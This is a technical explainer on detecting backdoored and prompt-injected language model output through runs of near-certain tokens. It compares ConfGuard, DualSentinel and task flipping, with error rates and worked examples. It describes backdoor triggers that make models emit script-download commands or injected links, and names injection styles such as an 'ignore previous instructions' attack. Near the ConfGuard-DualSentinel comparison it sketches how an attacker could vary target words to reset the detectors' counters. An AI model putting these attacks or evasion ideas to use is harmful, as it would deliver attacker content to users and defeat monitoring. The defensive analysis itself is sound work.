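Models that only continue text, known as base models, are less certain than the assistants that companies build from them. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the difference that alignment training makes, meaning the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. They used the branching factor, which converts average token entropy into an effective number of choices per step:

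$$B = e^{\bar H}$$

where $\bar H$ is the average token entropy in nats. A model that always chose among four equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 4, and one with no choice at all would have a branching factor of 1.

The researchers compared base and aligned versions of Llama-2 and Llama-3, taking 50 samples per prompt on tasks that ranged from exam questions to news and stories. Alignment made the branching factor 2 to 5 times smaller overall. At the start of an answer it sometimes fell much further, from about 12 to 1.2, perhaps because assistants learn to open in a few standard ways, such as with "Sure".

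A branching factor of 1.2 corresponds to an average entropy of 0.18 nats, which is well above 0.01. But an average of 0.18 could come from nine tokens near zero and one at 1.8, so it's compatible with many near-certain tokens. The study also kept only the most probable tokens that together made up 90% of the distribution, so a top token with a probability of 0.9 or more counted as the only choice. The branching factor is therefore good for comparing models, but an operator can't use it to work out how many tokens a detector would count as near-certain.

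The branching factor also tended to fall as an answer grew longer, even when the prompt was a string of random characters. To find out why, Yang, Li and Holtzman replaced the text a model had written so far with random tokens and let it continue. The branching factor rose sharply and then fell again, which suggests that models narrow their own options by building on what they have already written. A model's next steps also became less certain when a simulated environment returned the unexpected result that part of the model's plan had failed. An AI agent that receives results from other software may therefore have a different baseline from a chatbot running on the same model.

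Ordinary text tends to become more predictable as an answer goes on, which makes appended targets harder to spot. The injected link in Example B, for instance, comes after the summary. A threshold based on the first 50 tokens of benign answers could be too sensitive by token 1,000.

Output from reasoning models was even more certain. On exam questions, versions of Llama trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 had a lower branching factor than ordinary aligned versions at every length the researchers compared, including at the start. But the gaps can be small when even the base model has few likely options. With a lower temperature, which makes the software favour likely tokens more strongly, the 70-billion-parameter models had branching factors of 1.31 (base), 1.28 (aligned) and 1.23 (reasoning) on science and mathematics questions.

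A detector tuned on an older or less heavily trained model may therefore raise many more false alarms on a newer one. DualSentinel was tested on Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, and ConfGuard on Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and an early DeepSeek chat model. None of these models generates long reasoning before answering. But newer models don't always trigger more false alarms. In the tests by Pang and colleagues, DualSentinel wrongly flagged 16% of benign requests on Llama-2-13B but only 3% on the newer Qwen2.5-14B. Only measuring the false alarm rate on the model in use can show whether it has risen or fallen.

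### From single tokens to long runs

By default, ConfGuard and DualSentinel need a stretch of about ten tokens before they flag an answer in progress. How often benign answers contain such a stretch depends on more than the share of near-certain tokens, but a simple model gives a starting point.

Suppose each token in a 500-token answer has a 50% chance of an entropy below 0.01, independently of the others. A run of at least ten can start at the first token, with a probability of $0.5^{10}$. It can also start at any of the next 490 positions, if the token before is not near-certain and the following ten are, which has a probability of $0.5^{11}$. The expected number of such runs per answer is

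$$0.5^{10} + 490 \times 0.5^{11} \approx 0.24$$

and the probability of at least one is roughly $1 - e^{-0.24}$, or 21%. A detector that flagged every run of ten would thus raise a false alarm on about one benign answer in five.

The chance of at least one run of ten near-certain tokens changes sharply with the share of such tokens and the length of the answer. The table shows this chance, again assuming independence.

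| Share of tokens below 0.01 | 50-token answer | 500-token answer | 2,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 2% | 21% | 62% |
| 70% | 33% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The first column helps in interpreting published results, because Wang and colleagues limited outputs to 50 tokens when they tested ConfGuard. Low false positive rates at that length are weak evidence that the rates would stay low for answers ten or forty times as long.

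In real output, near-certain tokens tend to cluster. A model that is copying a sentence at one token will probably still be copying it at the next, and the same goes for a recited passage or the fixed parts of a JSON record. Even weak clustering makes long runs much more likely. Suppose half of all tokens are still near-certain, but the chance that the next token is near-certain is 60% after a near-certain token and 40% after an uncertain one. The probability of a run of ten near-certain tokens in a 500-token answer is then about 64%, compared with 21% if tokens were independent.

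Near-certain tokens can also alternate with uncertain ones, which makes long runs rarer. If every word were an uncertain token followed by a near-certain one, half the tokens would be near-certain but no run would be longer than one. Ordinary prose has some of this alternation, so long runs could be less common in free writing than the independent model predicts. They are probably more common than it predicts in text with a lot of copying, code or boilerplate.

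The 50% share is a poor estimate for everyday chat. It comes from one model solving competition problems, where it repeats expressions from line to line and each calculation has only one correct result. Requests for advice or a story can be answered in more ways. Much of the measured text was also reasoning, which some commercial services hide from customers, so a detector may have access only to the final answer, which is a different kind of text.

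### How to measure a baseline

An operator can replace these assumptions with counts from the service the detector will protect.

1. Take a random sample of real requests and run them with the same model version, system prompt and temperature as the live service. Real traffic may include attacks, so read the outputs with the longest near-certain runs and remove any that turn out to be coerced.
2. Label each request by task, such as factual questions, summaries, open-ended writing, JSON or exact repetition. Give each programming language its own label, and keep refusals separate. If the service returns the model's reasoning, analyse it separately from the answer.
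3. Calculate entropy from the same top-k probabilities that the detector will receive. For every run below the chosen limit, record its length, its position and its text, along with the length of the whole answer.
4. For each task, report the share of answers whose longest run reaches 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 tokens. Break the results down by answer length as well, since longer answers have more chances to contain a long run.

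The number of requests to sample depends on the false positive rate the operator wants to certify. A random sample may contain too few examples of rare tasks, in which case the operator can sample extra requests for those tasks and weight the results afterwards.

Suppose runs of ten or more appear in 2% of chat answers, 30% of code answers and 60% of JSON answers. If 70% of requests are chat, 20% code and 10% JSON, the overall rate is

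$$0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.1 \times 0.60 = 0.134$$

or 13.4%. If code grows to 40% of requests and chat shrinks to 50%, the rate rises to 19%, even though the model hasn't changed. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* gives a similar warning about its own thresholds, which came from equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions: anyone who uses them elsewhere has to recalibrate them on data from the new setting.

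If most of the long runs recorded in the JSON group are the same list of field names, the operator can exempt that exact list instead of raising the threshold for every request. A new model version can change all of these rates, so it makes sense to keep the sampled requests and rerun them after each update.

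## Flagging a suspicious run of tokens

ConfGuard and DualSentinel need a service that reports token probabilities, and several of the newest commercial models don't provide them.

### Which services report token probabilities

Services usually report log probabilities ("logprobs"). A detector recovers the probability as $p = e^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the log probability, so a logprob of −0.01005 means a probability of 0.99, and −0.001 means 0.999.

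OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, an API reference page, says developers can request log probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though the service may return fewer. Whether a model accepts the request can depend on its reasoning effort, a setting for how much it works through a problem before answering. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove log probabilities from their requests unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so they cannot return log probabilities, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists this among the changes that came with GPT-6 Astra in September. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning, and the guide implies that they then accept the request.

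Google has also restricted access to log probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that developers using Gemini models on Google's Vertex AI platform could see log probabilities for the chosen token and up to 20 alternatives. In August 2026, J_Kvt reported on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned none, although Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. A reply confirmed that the omission was intentional for all 3.x models.

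| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Up to 20 candidates, only with reasoning switched off |
| Gemini 3.x | Not available |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Available as of August 2026 |
| Open-weight model on the operator's own hardware | Full distribution |

Official support doesn't guarantee that a request will work. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, developers tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. All four returned the log probability of the chosen token, but requests for two or more candidate tokens worked only on GPT-5.1 and caused a server error on the others. According to a later post, GPT-5.4 could return 20 candidates, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

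Support for logprobs can also end without notice. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer described how Vertex AI began rejecting logprobs requests to two Gemini previews that had accepted them until that day. A detector should therefore report missing probabilities as a fault. If it treats them as a count of zero near-certain tokens, it will let every attack through.

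ConfGuard needs only the probability of the chosen token. Any token with a probability above 0.5 must be the most likely one, so a chosen token at 0.99 is also the top-1 token. At a near-certain step, the chosen token's probability differs from the top-1 probability only if the software picks an unlikely token, which happens less than once in a hundred such steps. DualSentinel also needs the list of candidate tokens.

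### How temperature and hidden reasoning affect the numbers

At a temperature of $T$, a token with an original probability of $p_i$ has the probability

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose one token has a probability of 0.9 and its only alternative has 0.1. A temperature of 0.5 raises the first to 0.988, and 0.2 raises it to 0.99998, so either detector would register an ordinary choice as near-certain.

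This matters only if the service reports probabilities after applying the temperature. An operator can check this by sending the same prompt at two temperatures and comparing the probabilities of the first token's candidates. Later tokens are less useful because the two outputs may already have diverged. If the first token's probabilities clearly differ, the operator needs a separate baseline for each temperature in use.

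The top_p setting can cause a similar distortion. It limits the choice to the most likely tokens that together reach a given total probability, such as 0.98. If a service rescaled the probabilities of the remaining tokens before reporting them, every token with an original probability of 0.98 or more would appear to have a probability of exactly 1.

A model that has worked out an answer in hidden reasoning may only have to write it up, so its visible text could be more certain than if it had answered directly. In Example A, the choice between "Canberra" and "The capital of Australia is Canberra" might already be settled before the first visible token. Under attack, the model could likewise decide in its reasoning whether to obey an injected instruction. Where an operator can see the probabilities for both the reasoning and the visible text, it makes sense to restart the count where the visible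 text begins, since a run that spans both isn't a single piece of output.

### Calculating entropy from a partial list

Pang and colleagues first rescale the reported probabilities so that they sum to one:

$$q_{(i)} = \frac{p_{(i)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_{(j)}}$$

Here $p_{(1)}$ is the highest probability, $p_{(2)}$ the second highest, and so on up to $k$. They then calculate the entropy at that step:

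$$e = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} q_{(i)} \ln q_{(i)}$$

A short list of candidates can make an uncertain prediction look certain. The four candidates after "So long and thanks for" had an entropy of 1.21. If only the top two are kept, their probabilities of 0.44 and 0.33 rescale to 0.57 and 0.43, and the entropy falls to 0.68. With only one candidate, the rescaled probability is always 1 and the entropy always zero, whatever the model's uncertainty.

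A service that returns fewer candidates than requested could therefore set off a false alarm on varied text. To avoid this, the detector should check the length of each list and add up the original probabilities. A total of 0.9999 means the list leaves out little, but a total of 0.7 means it leaves out much of the uncertainty, so the detector shouldn't count the token as near-certain.

### How ConfGuard counts tokens

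ConfGuard uses a single counter, which starts at zero. For each new token:

1. If the top-1 probability is above 0.99, add one to the counter. Otherwise, set it back to zero.
2. If the counter is above 10, flag the output and stop generating.
3. If the model has ended its output or reached the length limit, accept the output as normal.

The alarm goes off at the eleventh consecutive token above 0.99. In a test by Wang and colleagues, the check raised average response time from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds and did not increase memory use.

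In their main experiment, they trained backdoors into Llama-3.1-8B with five kinds of trigger: rare letter strings, a sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. Each trigger was meant to make the model output a command that downloads and runs a script. Half of the test prompts contained the trigger, and the software always picked the most likely token.

| Dataset | Average TPR | Average FPR | FPR across the five triggers |
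|---|---|---|---|
| SIQA | 99.4% | 1.7% | 0.1–7.3% |
| UltraChat | 99.3% | 5.3% | 4.3–6.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 97.0% | 7.8% | 0.1–22.0% |

The last column matters because false positives come from prompts without a trigger. The five models in each row answered the same kind of clean questions and differed mainly in their backdoors. On CommonsenseQA, that difference made the false positive rate range from below 0.1% to 22%. So a rate measured on one fine-tuned model may be badly wrong for another, even if both started from the same base and do the same job.

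Qwen2.5-7B did worse on CommonsenseQA, with an average false positive rate of 18.6% for the same target. The highest rate in the study was 60.1%, for a Qwen model with a rare-letter trigger and a web address as its target.

Earlier training on similar questions, the cause Wang and colleagues suspect, can't fully explain the high FPR, because all the Qwen models had that training, and with a poetry trigger and web page code as the target, Qwen's FPR on the same dataset was only 3.5%. Another of their tests also suggests that seeing the data isn't enough to cause a high FPR. They ran ConfGuard on 2,000 examples that the Llama models had been fine-tuned on, and the average FPR was between about 1% and 5% for most combinations of dataset and target. The highest average was 9%, on CommonsenseQA with a web address as the target. But the Llama models had gone through those examples only two to five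 times, and Qwen may have seen similar questions more often.

The FPR was much steadier on UltraChat, staying between 3.0% and 7.3% for every combination of three models, five triggers and three targets. UltraChat contains many kinds of task with free-form answers, which Wang and colleagues think creates more branch points. It's the closest of the three datasets to ordinary chatbot traffic, so about 5% is a better guide to the FPR on short chat answers than the 1.7% on SIQA.

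Pang and colleagues later tested ConfGuard on other models and data, and found far more false alarms. On Alpaca, a collection of general instructions, the average FPR was 32.9% for Llama-2 models and 17.5% for Qwen2.5 models. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, the averages were 22.2% and 16.4%. The average TPR was at least 98% in all four cases. Longer answers might account for part of the difference, since the original tests had a 50-token limit. Pang and colleagues have a competing method to promote, but they used ConfGuard's published settings.

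### Changing ConfGuard's thresholds

Wang and colleagues varied both thresholds on Llama. As they raised the probability threshold towards 0.98, the false positive rate fell sharply and the true positive rate stayed close to 100%. Above 0.99, the true positive rate began to fall, mostly on CommonsenseQA. They recommend a value between 0.98 and 0.995, depending on whether an operator cares more about missed attacks or false alarms.

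The best length threshold depended on the dataset. On UltraChat and SIQA, requiring a longer run reduced false alarms with almost no loss in TPR, and a threshold of about 14 worked best. On CommonsenseQA, raising the threshold above 9 lowered the TPR and barely improved the FPR. The default of 10 is a compromise between these datasets.

The length of the target also limits how far an operator can raise the threshold, since a fixed string can't produce a run much longer than itself. In Pang and colleagues' tests with "Trump is mediocre" as the target, ConfGuard's TPR never exceeded 0.2%, while its FPR was still 15–20%.

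Lowering the threshold far enough to catch such a string isn't practical for long answers. Suppose half of all tokens are near-certain, independently of one another. A 500-token answer would then contain almost eight runs of five or more near-certain tokens on average, and ConfGuard would flag nearly every such answer.

Wang and colleagues also tried replacing the counter with a perplexity score for each window, which in effect tests whether the probabilities of ten tokens multiply to more than

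$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.904$$

This allows one uncertain token if the others are confident enough. Nine tokens at 0.9999 and one at 0.91 have a product of 0.909, which passes, whereas ConfGuard's counter would reset to zero at the 0.91. The perplexity version had higher average FPRs than the counter on all three datasets: 5.2% on SIQA, 11.3% on UltraChat and 12.1% on CommonsenseQA. But it caught more attacks on CommonsenseQA, with a TPR of 99.5% compared with 97.0%. An operator who expects weakly trained backdoors might accept the extra false alarms, but for most purposes the counter looks better.

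### DualSentinel's first stage

DualSentinel first looks for an entropy lull, and then re-runs the prompt with a changed task if it finds one. At each step $t$, the first stage takes the last five entropies and calculates their mean and standard deviation:

$$\mu_t = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=t-4}^{t} e_j \qquad \sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=t-4}^{t}(e_j-\mu_t)^2}$$

A window of five tokens counts towards a lull if it meets two conditions. The low-magnitude condition is that the mean is no higher than 0.01:

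$$\mu_t \le 0.01$$

The stable-trend condition is that the mean stays within one standard deviation of the previous mean:

$$\mu_{t-1}-\sigma_{t-1} \le \mu_t \le \mu_{t-1}+\sigma_{t-1}$$

The detector flags the output when six consecutive windows meet both conditions, which Pang and colleagues call a "sustained lull".

Six windows of five tokens cover only ten different tokens, because each window moves forward by one. The first window covers tokens 1 to 5, and the sixth covers 6 to 10. In general, $C$ windows of $H$ tokens cover $C + H - 1$ tokens. Pang and colleagues describe their requirement of six steps as more relaxed than ConfGuard's ten, but the two requirements cover ten and eleven tokens, respectively.

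The stable-trend condition is easier to understand in another form. When the window moves forward, one entropy enters and one leaves, so the mean changes by a fifth of the difference between them. The condition is therefore the same as

$$|e_t - e_{t-5}| \le 5\sigma_{t-1}$$

The check fails when the new entropy is far outside the recent range. In a very flat run that range is tiny, so even a small rise can restart the count. If five entropies are equal, $\sigma$ is zero and any change restarts it. This could happen when a service rounds its probabilities. An implementer can set a small minimum for $\sigma$ so that tiny changes don't restart the count.

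A separate rule covers short outputs. If a run of fewer than six consecutive windows meets both conditions and the model then ends its output, DualSentinel flags a "completed lull". This explains how it can detect a target as short as "Trump is mediocre". That output has barely enough tokens to fill one window, so the software presumably uses shorter windows at the start, and anyone rebuilding the detector will have to decide how to handle them.

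The short-output rule can also flag benign answers. In Example A, "Canberra" followed by the end of the output could trigger it, as could a confident "Yes". A system that sorts messages into fixed categories produces almost only short, predictable answers, and the rule might flag most of them. Taken literally, the rule also covers a long answer that ends with a few near-certain tokens, such as a standard closing phrase.

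Pang and colleagues varied the number of tokens per window and the number of windows. In the complete detector, which includes the second check, raising either number reduced both TPR and FPR slightly. Without that check, the TPR was very high but the FPR was above 14%.

### What an entropy limit of 0.01 means

The entropy limit and ConfGuard's probability threshold are hard to compare directly, but a bound links them. Let the top token have a rescaled probability of $1-\varepsilon$, so that the other candidates share $\varepsilon$. Entropy is highest when they share it equally, with $\varepsilon/(k-1)$ each. Substituting this into the entropy formula gives

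$$e_{\max} = -(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - (k-1)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{k-1}\ln\frac{\varepsilon}{k-1}$$

which simplifies to

$$e_{\max} = -(1-\varepsilon)\ln(1-\varepsilon) - \varepsilon\ln\varepsilon + \varepsilon\ln(k-1)$$

Entropy is lowest when a single alternative has all of $\varepsilon$. In that case, the last term disappears.

With 20 candidates and a top-1 probability of 0.99, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the maximum is

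$$0.0099 + 0.0461 + 0.0294 \approx 0.085$$

The minimum is 0.056. Every token right at ConfGuard's threshold therefore has an entropy between about 5.6 and 8.5 times DualSentinel's limit.

An entropy of 0.01 corresponds to a top-1 probability between 0.9987 and 0.9991, depending on how the alternatives share the rest. An entropy limit of 0.01 is therefore roughly a top-1 threshold of 0.999, which leaves the alternatives about a tenth of the probability that ConfGuard does. Pang and colleagues derive the bound to show that entropy approaches zero as the top token's probability approaches one, but they chose the value of 0.01 empirically.

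Averaging makes DualSentinel a little more tolerant of single tokens. Five entropies with a mean of 0.01 add up to 0.05, so no token in the window can have an entropy above 0.05. Each token's top-1 probability must then be at least 0.991, by the lower bound. That is still above 0.99, so ConfGuard would count every token in a sustained lull. It could miss one only if a noticeable share of the probability lies outside the 20 candidates.

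So once a sustained lull reaches eleven tokens, ConfGuard will almost always flag it too. DualSentinel's first stage catches extra attacks mainly among short outputs, through its completed-lull rule, and otherwise adds little to ConfGuard except a stricter threshold. Most of DualSentinel's advantage on false alarms must therefore come from its second check.

### Both rules on one example

The table shows an invented trace for Example B, where the model finishes a summary and then adds the attacker's link, starting at token 3. For simplicity, each step has only two candidate tokens, so the probability of one determines the entropy. The "lull count" is the number of consecutive windows that meet both of DualSentinel's conditions.

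| Token | Top-1 probability | Entropy | ConfGuard count | Mean of last five entropies | Lull count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.673 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.500 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.135 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 4 | 0.9990 | 0.008 | 1 | – | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 2 | 0.264 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 3 | 0.129 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.9998 | 0.002 | 4 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.003 | 1 |
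| 9 | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 6 | 0.002 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.9998 | 0.002 | 7 | 0.002 | 3 |
| 11 | 0.9999 | 0.001 | 8 | 0.002 | 4 |
| 12 | 0.9995 | 0.004 | 9 | 0.002 | 5 |
| 13 | 0.9998 | 0.002 | 10 | 0.002 | **6, flagged** |
| 14 | 0.9999 | 0.001 | **11, flagged** | 0.002 | – |

DualSentinel flags the output at token 13 and ConfGuard at token 14. DualSentinel starts counting late because its windows must first move past the uncertain tokens, but it then needs only six steps.

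A small change to one token can reverse the order in which the two methods flag the output. If token 9 had a top-1 probability of 0.995 and an entropy of 0.031, ConfGuard would keep counting and still flag the output at token 14. The mean entropy in DualSentinel's window would be 0.0076, still below the limit, but the stable-trend condition would fail because entropy would rise by 0.024 from token 4 to token 9, while five standard deviations of the previous window is only 0.013. The lull count would restart at token 10 and reach six at token 15 if that token was also near-certain.

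A larger dip restarts both detectors. If token 9 had a probability of 0.985, ConfGuard's count would return to zero, and it couldn't flag the output before token 20. DualSentinel couldn't reach six until token 19, after token 9 had left its window. If the link ended at token 17, neither detector would find a run long enough to flag, although DualSentinel might still catch the link with its short-output rule if nothing followed it.

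An attacker could exploit this by giving the model a real choice at some words. A backdoor might use several versions of the target that differ at every eighth or ninth word. An injected instruction might leave a few words open, such as a greeting or a product name. Each dip below 0.99 would restart ConfGuard's count, and the output would still contain the parts the attacker cares about. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Pang and colleagues report testing against such an attacker.

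### Running the rule on a live service

Operators can use Example C as a regular self-test by asking the model to print a fixed sentence of about 25 tokens and checking that the detector flags it. If it doesn't, the service may have stopped returning probabilities or changed how it reports them. The test is also worth repeating with each new model version, as OpenAI already has separate guidance for its GPT-6.2 models.

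Both detectors stop the output when they raise an alarm, but by then the model has already produced ten or eleven tokens of the run. If the service sends text to users as the model writes it, they will have seen those tokens, which could be most of a link or a command. Holding back the latest eleven tokens until the detector has checked them prevents this but adds a short delay.

Stopping generation when the alarm goes off also cuts off the string that a reviewer will want to examine. It is often better to let the model finish, withhold the output from the user, and save the text of the run, its position, the token probabilities and the full prompt. The reviewer can then see whether the run was a malicious command or a list of JSON field names. The next check also requires the saved prompt, because it gives the model the same input with a different task.

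## Re-running the prompt with a changed task

DualSentinel's second check, which Pang and colleagues call task flipping, runs a flagged prompt again with an extra instruction that changes the task. If the output is near-certain again, DualSentinel reports an attack. The check removes many false alarms, but it depends on the extra instruction overriding a harmless request and failing to override a malicious one, and models don't reliably behave this way.

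### How task flipping works

1. When the first stage finds an entropy lull, the system stops the output.
2. It puts a new instruction in front of the original prompt. The example from Pang and colleagues is "Reimagine the following instruction creatively but keep its core meaning and intent."
3. The model runs on the longer prompt, and the same entropy rule checks the new output.
4. If a second lull appears, the system stops the run immediately and reports an attack. If the run ends without one, the system dismisses the alarm and lets the model finish its original answer.

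Benign certainty should depend on the original task. The question about Australia's capital has one correct answer but can be reworded in many ways, so a model asked to reword it should no longer be near-certain. A trigger or an injected command is still in the prompt after the change and should produce the target sequence again.

Two survival rates determine how much the check helps. Let $F_1$ be the share of benign requests that the first stage flags, and $s_b$ the share of those in which a lull returns. Let $T_1$ and $s_a$ be the same quantities for attacks. Then

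$$\text{FPR} = F_1 \times s_b \qquad\qquad \text{TPR} = T_1 \times s_a$$

If the first stage flags 20% of benign requests and a lull returns in a quarter of those, the final false positive rate is 5%. The check can lower both the false positive rate and the detection rate, but can't raise either. Missing an attack at this point is also risky, because the system then completes the original answer and delivers the target.

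### Whether the text has to match

Pang and colleagues' procedure repeats the entropy check on the second output and stops at the first low-entropy stretch, without comparing the two texts. As described, any such stretch counts as confirmation of an attack, even if it shares no words with the one in the first output. In the abstract of the version published at USENIX Security in August 2026, they also describe confirming an attack when the entropy pattern persists. In one passage, however, they describe the returning stretch as corresponding to the "identical target sequence".

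That could cause false alarms, because the new task may also produce predictable text. An assistant might begin with a stock sentence such as "Here is a creative reimagining of the instruction you provided". If the model is near-certain of ten tokens in a row, DualSentinel will report an attack before the rewritten request begins. Comparing the two outputs would prevent this, since the original contained no such sentence.

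A detector for models that take images as well as text does compare them. Rong, Huang and colleagues, in *Probing Semantic Insensitivity for Inference-Time Backdoor Defense in Multimodal Large Language Model*, study backdoors whose trigger is a pattern in the image and whose target is a fixed answer. Their method replaces every token of the user's question with a random one and runs the model again. It first looks for phrases of at least $L$ tokens that occur in both the original output $a$ and the new output $\tilde a$:

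$$\text{Overlap}(a,\tilde a) = \{\, s \subset a \cap \tilde a : |s| \ge L \,\}$$

If there are any, it compares the average token entropies of the two outputs:

$$\text{CDG} = |\bar H(a) - \bar H(\tilde a)|$$

The method reports a backdoor only if this gap is also small. In clean samples, average entropy rose as Rong and colleagues replaced more of the question with random words. This replacement works because the trigger is in the image. In a text-only model it would erase the trigger, so DualSentinel keeps the whole prompt and adds to it.

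How much of the text a detector compares affects how many attacks it catches. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) protects AI agents, which act through tools such as email or payment functions. Its detector re-runs the agent without the user's task, keeping only the data the agent has retrieved, and reports an attack if the agent still makes a similar tool call. With this detector, 0.95% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded. Comparing the whole response instead of just the tool calls raised this to 17.33%, because the surrounding text often differed even when the malicious call was the same.

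For forced text, this suggests comparing only the near-certain stretches. The second run would also take longer, because it would have to continue past any lull that doesn't match. In Example B, the link might not return until the end.

### Results on open models

In their March 2026 evaluation, Pang and colleagues trained backdoors into Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The triggers were a word, a phrase, a sentence, and a pair of strings that had to appear together. They tested prompt injection on Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-14B with four methods:

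- "Ignore" tells the model to disregard its previous instructions.
- "Complete" adds a fake answer to the user's request and then gives a new command.
- "Tree" presents the malicious command as the next step in the conversation.
- "System" changes the system prompt.

They drew 1,000 test samples from each of the Alpaca and XSum datasets, making sure none had been used to train the backdoors. The table shows results averaged over the four attacks on each model, with a one-sentence refusal as the target.

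| Model and attack | Dataset | DualSentinel TPR | DualSentinel FPR | ConfGuard TPR | ConfGuard FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, backdoors | Alpaca | 100% | 10.4% | 100% | 34.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, backdoors | XSum | 99.5% | 8.3% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Llama-2-13B, injections | Alpaca | 93.3% | 16.0% | 96.8% | 31.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, injections | XSum | 93.6% | 2.8% | 99.5% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, backdoors | Alpaca | 100% | 7.0% | 100% | 20.0% |
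| Qwen2.5-7B, backdoors | XSum | 99.5% | 6.4% | 100% | 23.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, injections | Alpaca | 93.0% | 3.0% | 96.0% | 15.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, injections | XSum | 99.4% | 1.6% | 99.3% | 9.3% |

Across individual tests, DualSentinel's false positive rate ranged from 1.6% to 16%, and ConfGuard's from 9.3% to 34.5%. DualSentinel's average true positive rate for each combination of dataset and model family was between 96.5% and 99.5%, usually slightly below ConfGuard's. Pang and colleagues describe DualSentinel's false positive rates as at least 2.5 times lower than ConfGuard's. That is true of the averages for each dataset and model family, but on Llama-2-13B with Alpaca, DualSentinel's rate was only half of ConfGuard's.

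In the March abstract, Pang and colleagues also claimed "near-zero false positives", which is inconsistent with a range that reaches 16%. In the abstract of the August version, they changed the phrase to "the lowest false positives" and limited their claims to attacks that force a particular sequence. Even "lowest" needs a qualification, because ONION, a detector that looks for odd words in the prompt, had an average false positive rate of about 1% or less on the Qwen2.5 models in the March tests, though it missed most attacks.

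Every false positive in the table is a benign request that produced a lull in both runs. With Llama-2-13B and Alpaca, this happened for about 160 of 1,000 requests. So the assumption behind the check fails for some requests, but the evaluation doesn't break these cases down by type.

### Other targets and closed models

With the short target "Trump is mediocre", the average TPR was 92.3% and the average FPR was 4.4%. When the target was a web address on its own, the average FPR was 12.2%. These results don't show that the short target lowered the FPR, because Pang and colleagues tested it only on Qwen2.5 models, while the web address test included Llama-2-13B, which had an FPR of 16%.

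When the model answered normally and then added the web address, the average TPR was 99.0% and the average FPR 9.5%. The false positives came mostly from Qwen2.5-7B models with backdoors. Their FPR was 8.5–13.0%, compared with 6.0–8.1% for the same base model when its backdoor printed only the long refusal. As with ConfGuard, the training that installs a backdoor seems to affect how often clean prompts cause false positives.

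Pang and colleagues also tested two OpenAI models. They couldn't install backdoors in them, and the Ignore and Tree injections seldom succeeded, so the results for these models cover only the Complete and System injections.

| Model | Dataset | TPR, Complete | TPR, System | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Alpaca | 96.0% | 100% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o | XSum | 99.6% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Alpaca | 87.2% | 97.1% | 3.6% |
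| GPT-4o-mini | XSum | 97.2% | 100% | 0.4% |

The 0% is weaker evidence for task flipping than it looks. XSum contains only summarising tasks, and a model can word a summary in many ways. If the first stage rarely flagged these summaries, the second check was rarely needed. Alpaca contains a wider range of tasks, and all six models had a higher average FPR on it than on XSum.

### How much the second check contributes

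Pang and colleagues tested DualSentinel with and without the flip on Qwen2.5-14B with injections and Llama-2-7B with backdoors. Without the flip, the FPR was above 14%. Adding it cut the FPR by at least half and left the TPR nearly unchanged. In the formula, $s_b$ was therefore at most 0.5 in these tests, and $s_a$ was close to 1.

At most half of the false alarms survived the re-run, but a survival rate near that limit could be a serious problem on other traffic. Suppose a service answers mostly short factual questions and the first stage flags 60% of them. If a lull returned in half of those cases, the final FPR would be 30%.

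On the Qwen2.5 models with Alpaca, DualSentinel increased the average generation time for benign requests by 0.8%. It reduced the time for attacks by 2.8% because it can stop both runs early. Pang and colleagues also timed benign requests that ConfGuard often misjudged, and found increases of 1.7% to 15.3%. MELON roughly doubles the number of model calls because it re-runs the agent at every step.

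A single request can be delayed much longer than these averages. To dismiss a false alarm, the system has to wait for the whole second output and then finish the first, so the request takes about twice as long if the two are similar in length. The average stays low because most requests never reach the second check, and those that DualSentinel wrongly confirms as attacks stop early. An operator could shorten the wait by letting the original answer continue in the background and holding it back until the check is complete. The second run would still require as much computation, and attacks would require more because the system would also finish the original answer.

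### The four examples after the flip

The result depends on whether the model rewrites the request or carries it out.

| Example | If the model rewrites the request | If the model carries out the request |
|---|---|---|
| A: capital of Australia | A reworded question, so the alarm is dismissed | "Canberra" again, so probably a false alarm |
| B: injected link | The attack may be missed, unless the model copies the link into its rewritten version | The link returns, and DualSentinel confirms the attack |
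| C: exact sentence for the user | The alarm is dismissed only if the model rewords the sentence itself | The sentence returns, causing a false alarm |
| D: backdoored refusal | The refusal disappears, and the attack is missed | The trigger produces the refusal again, and DualSentinel confirms the attack |

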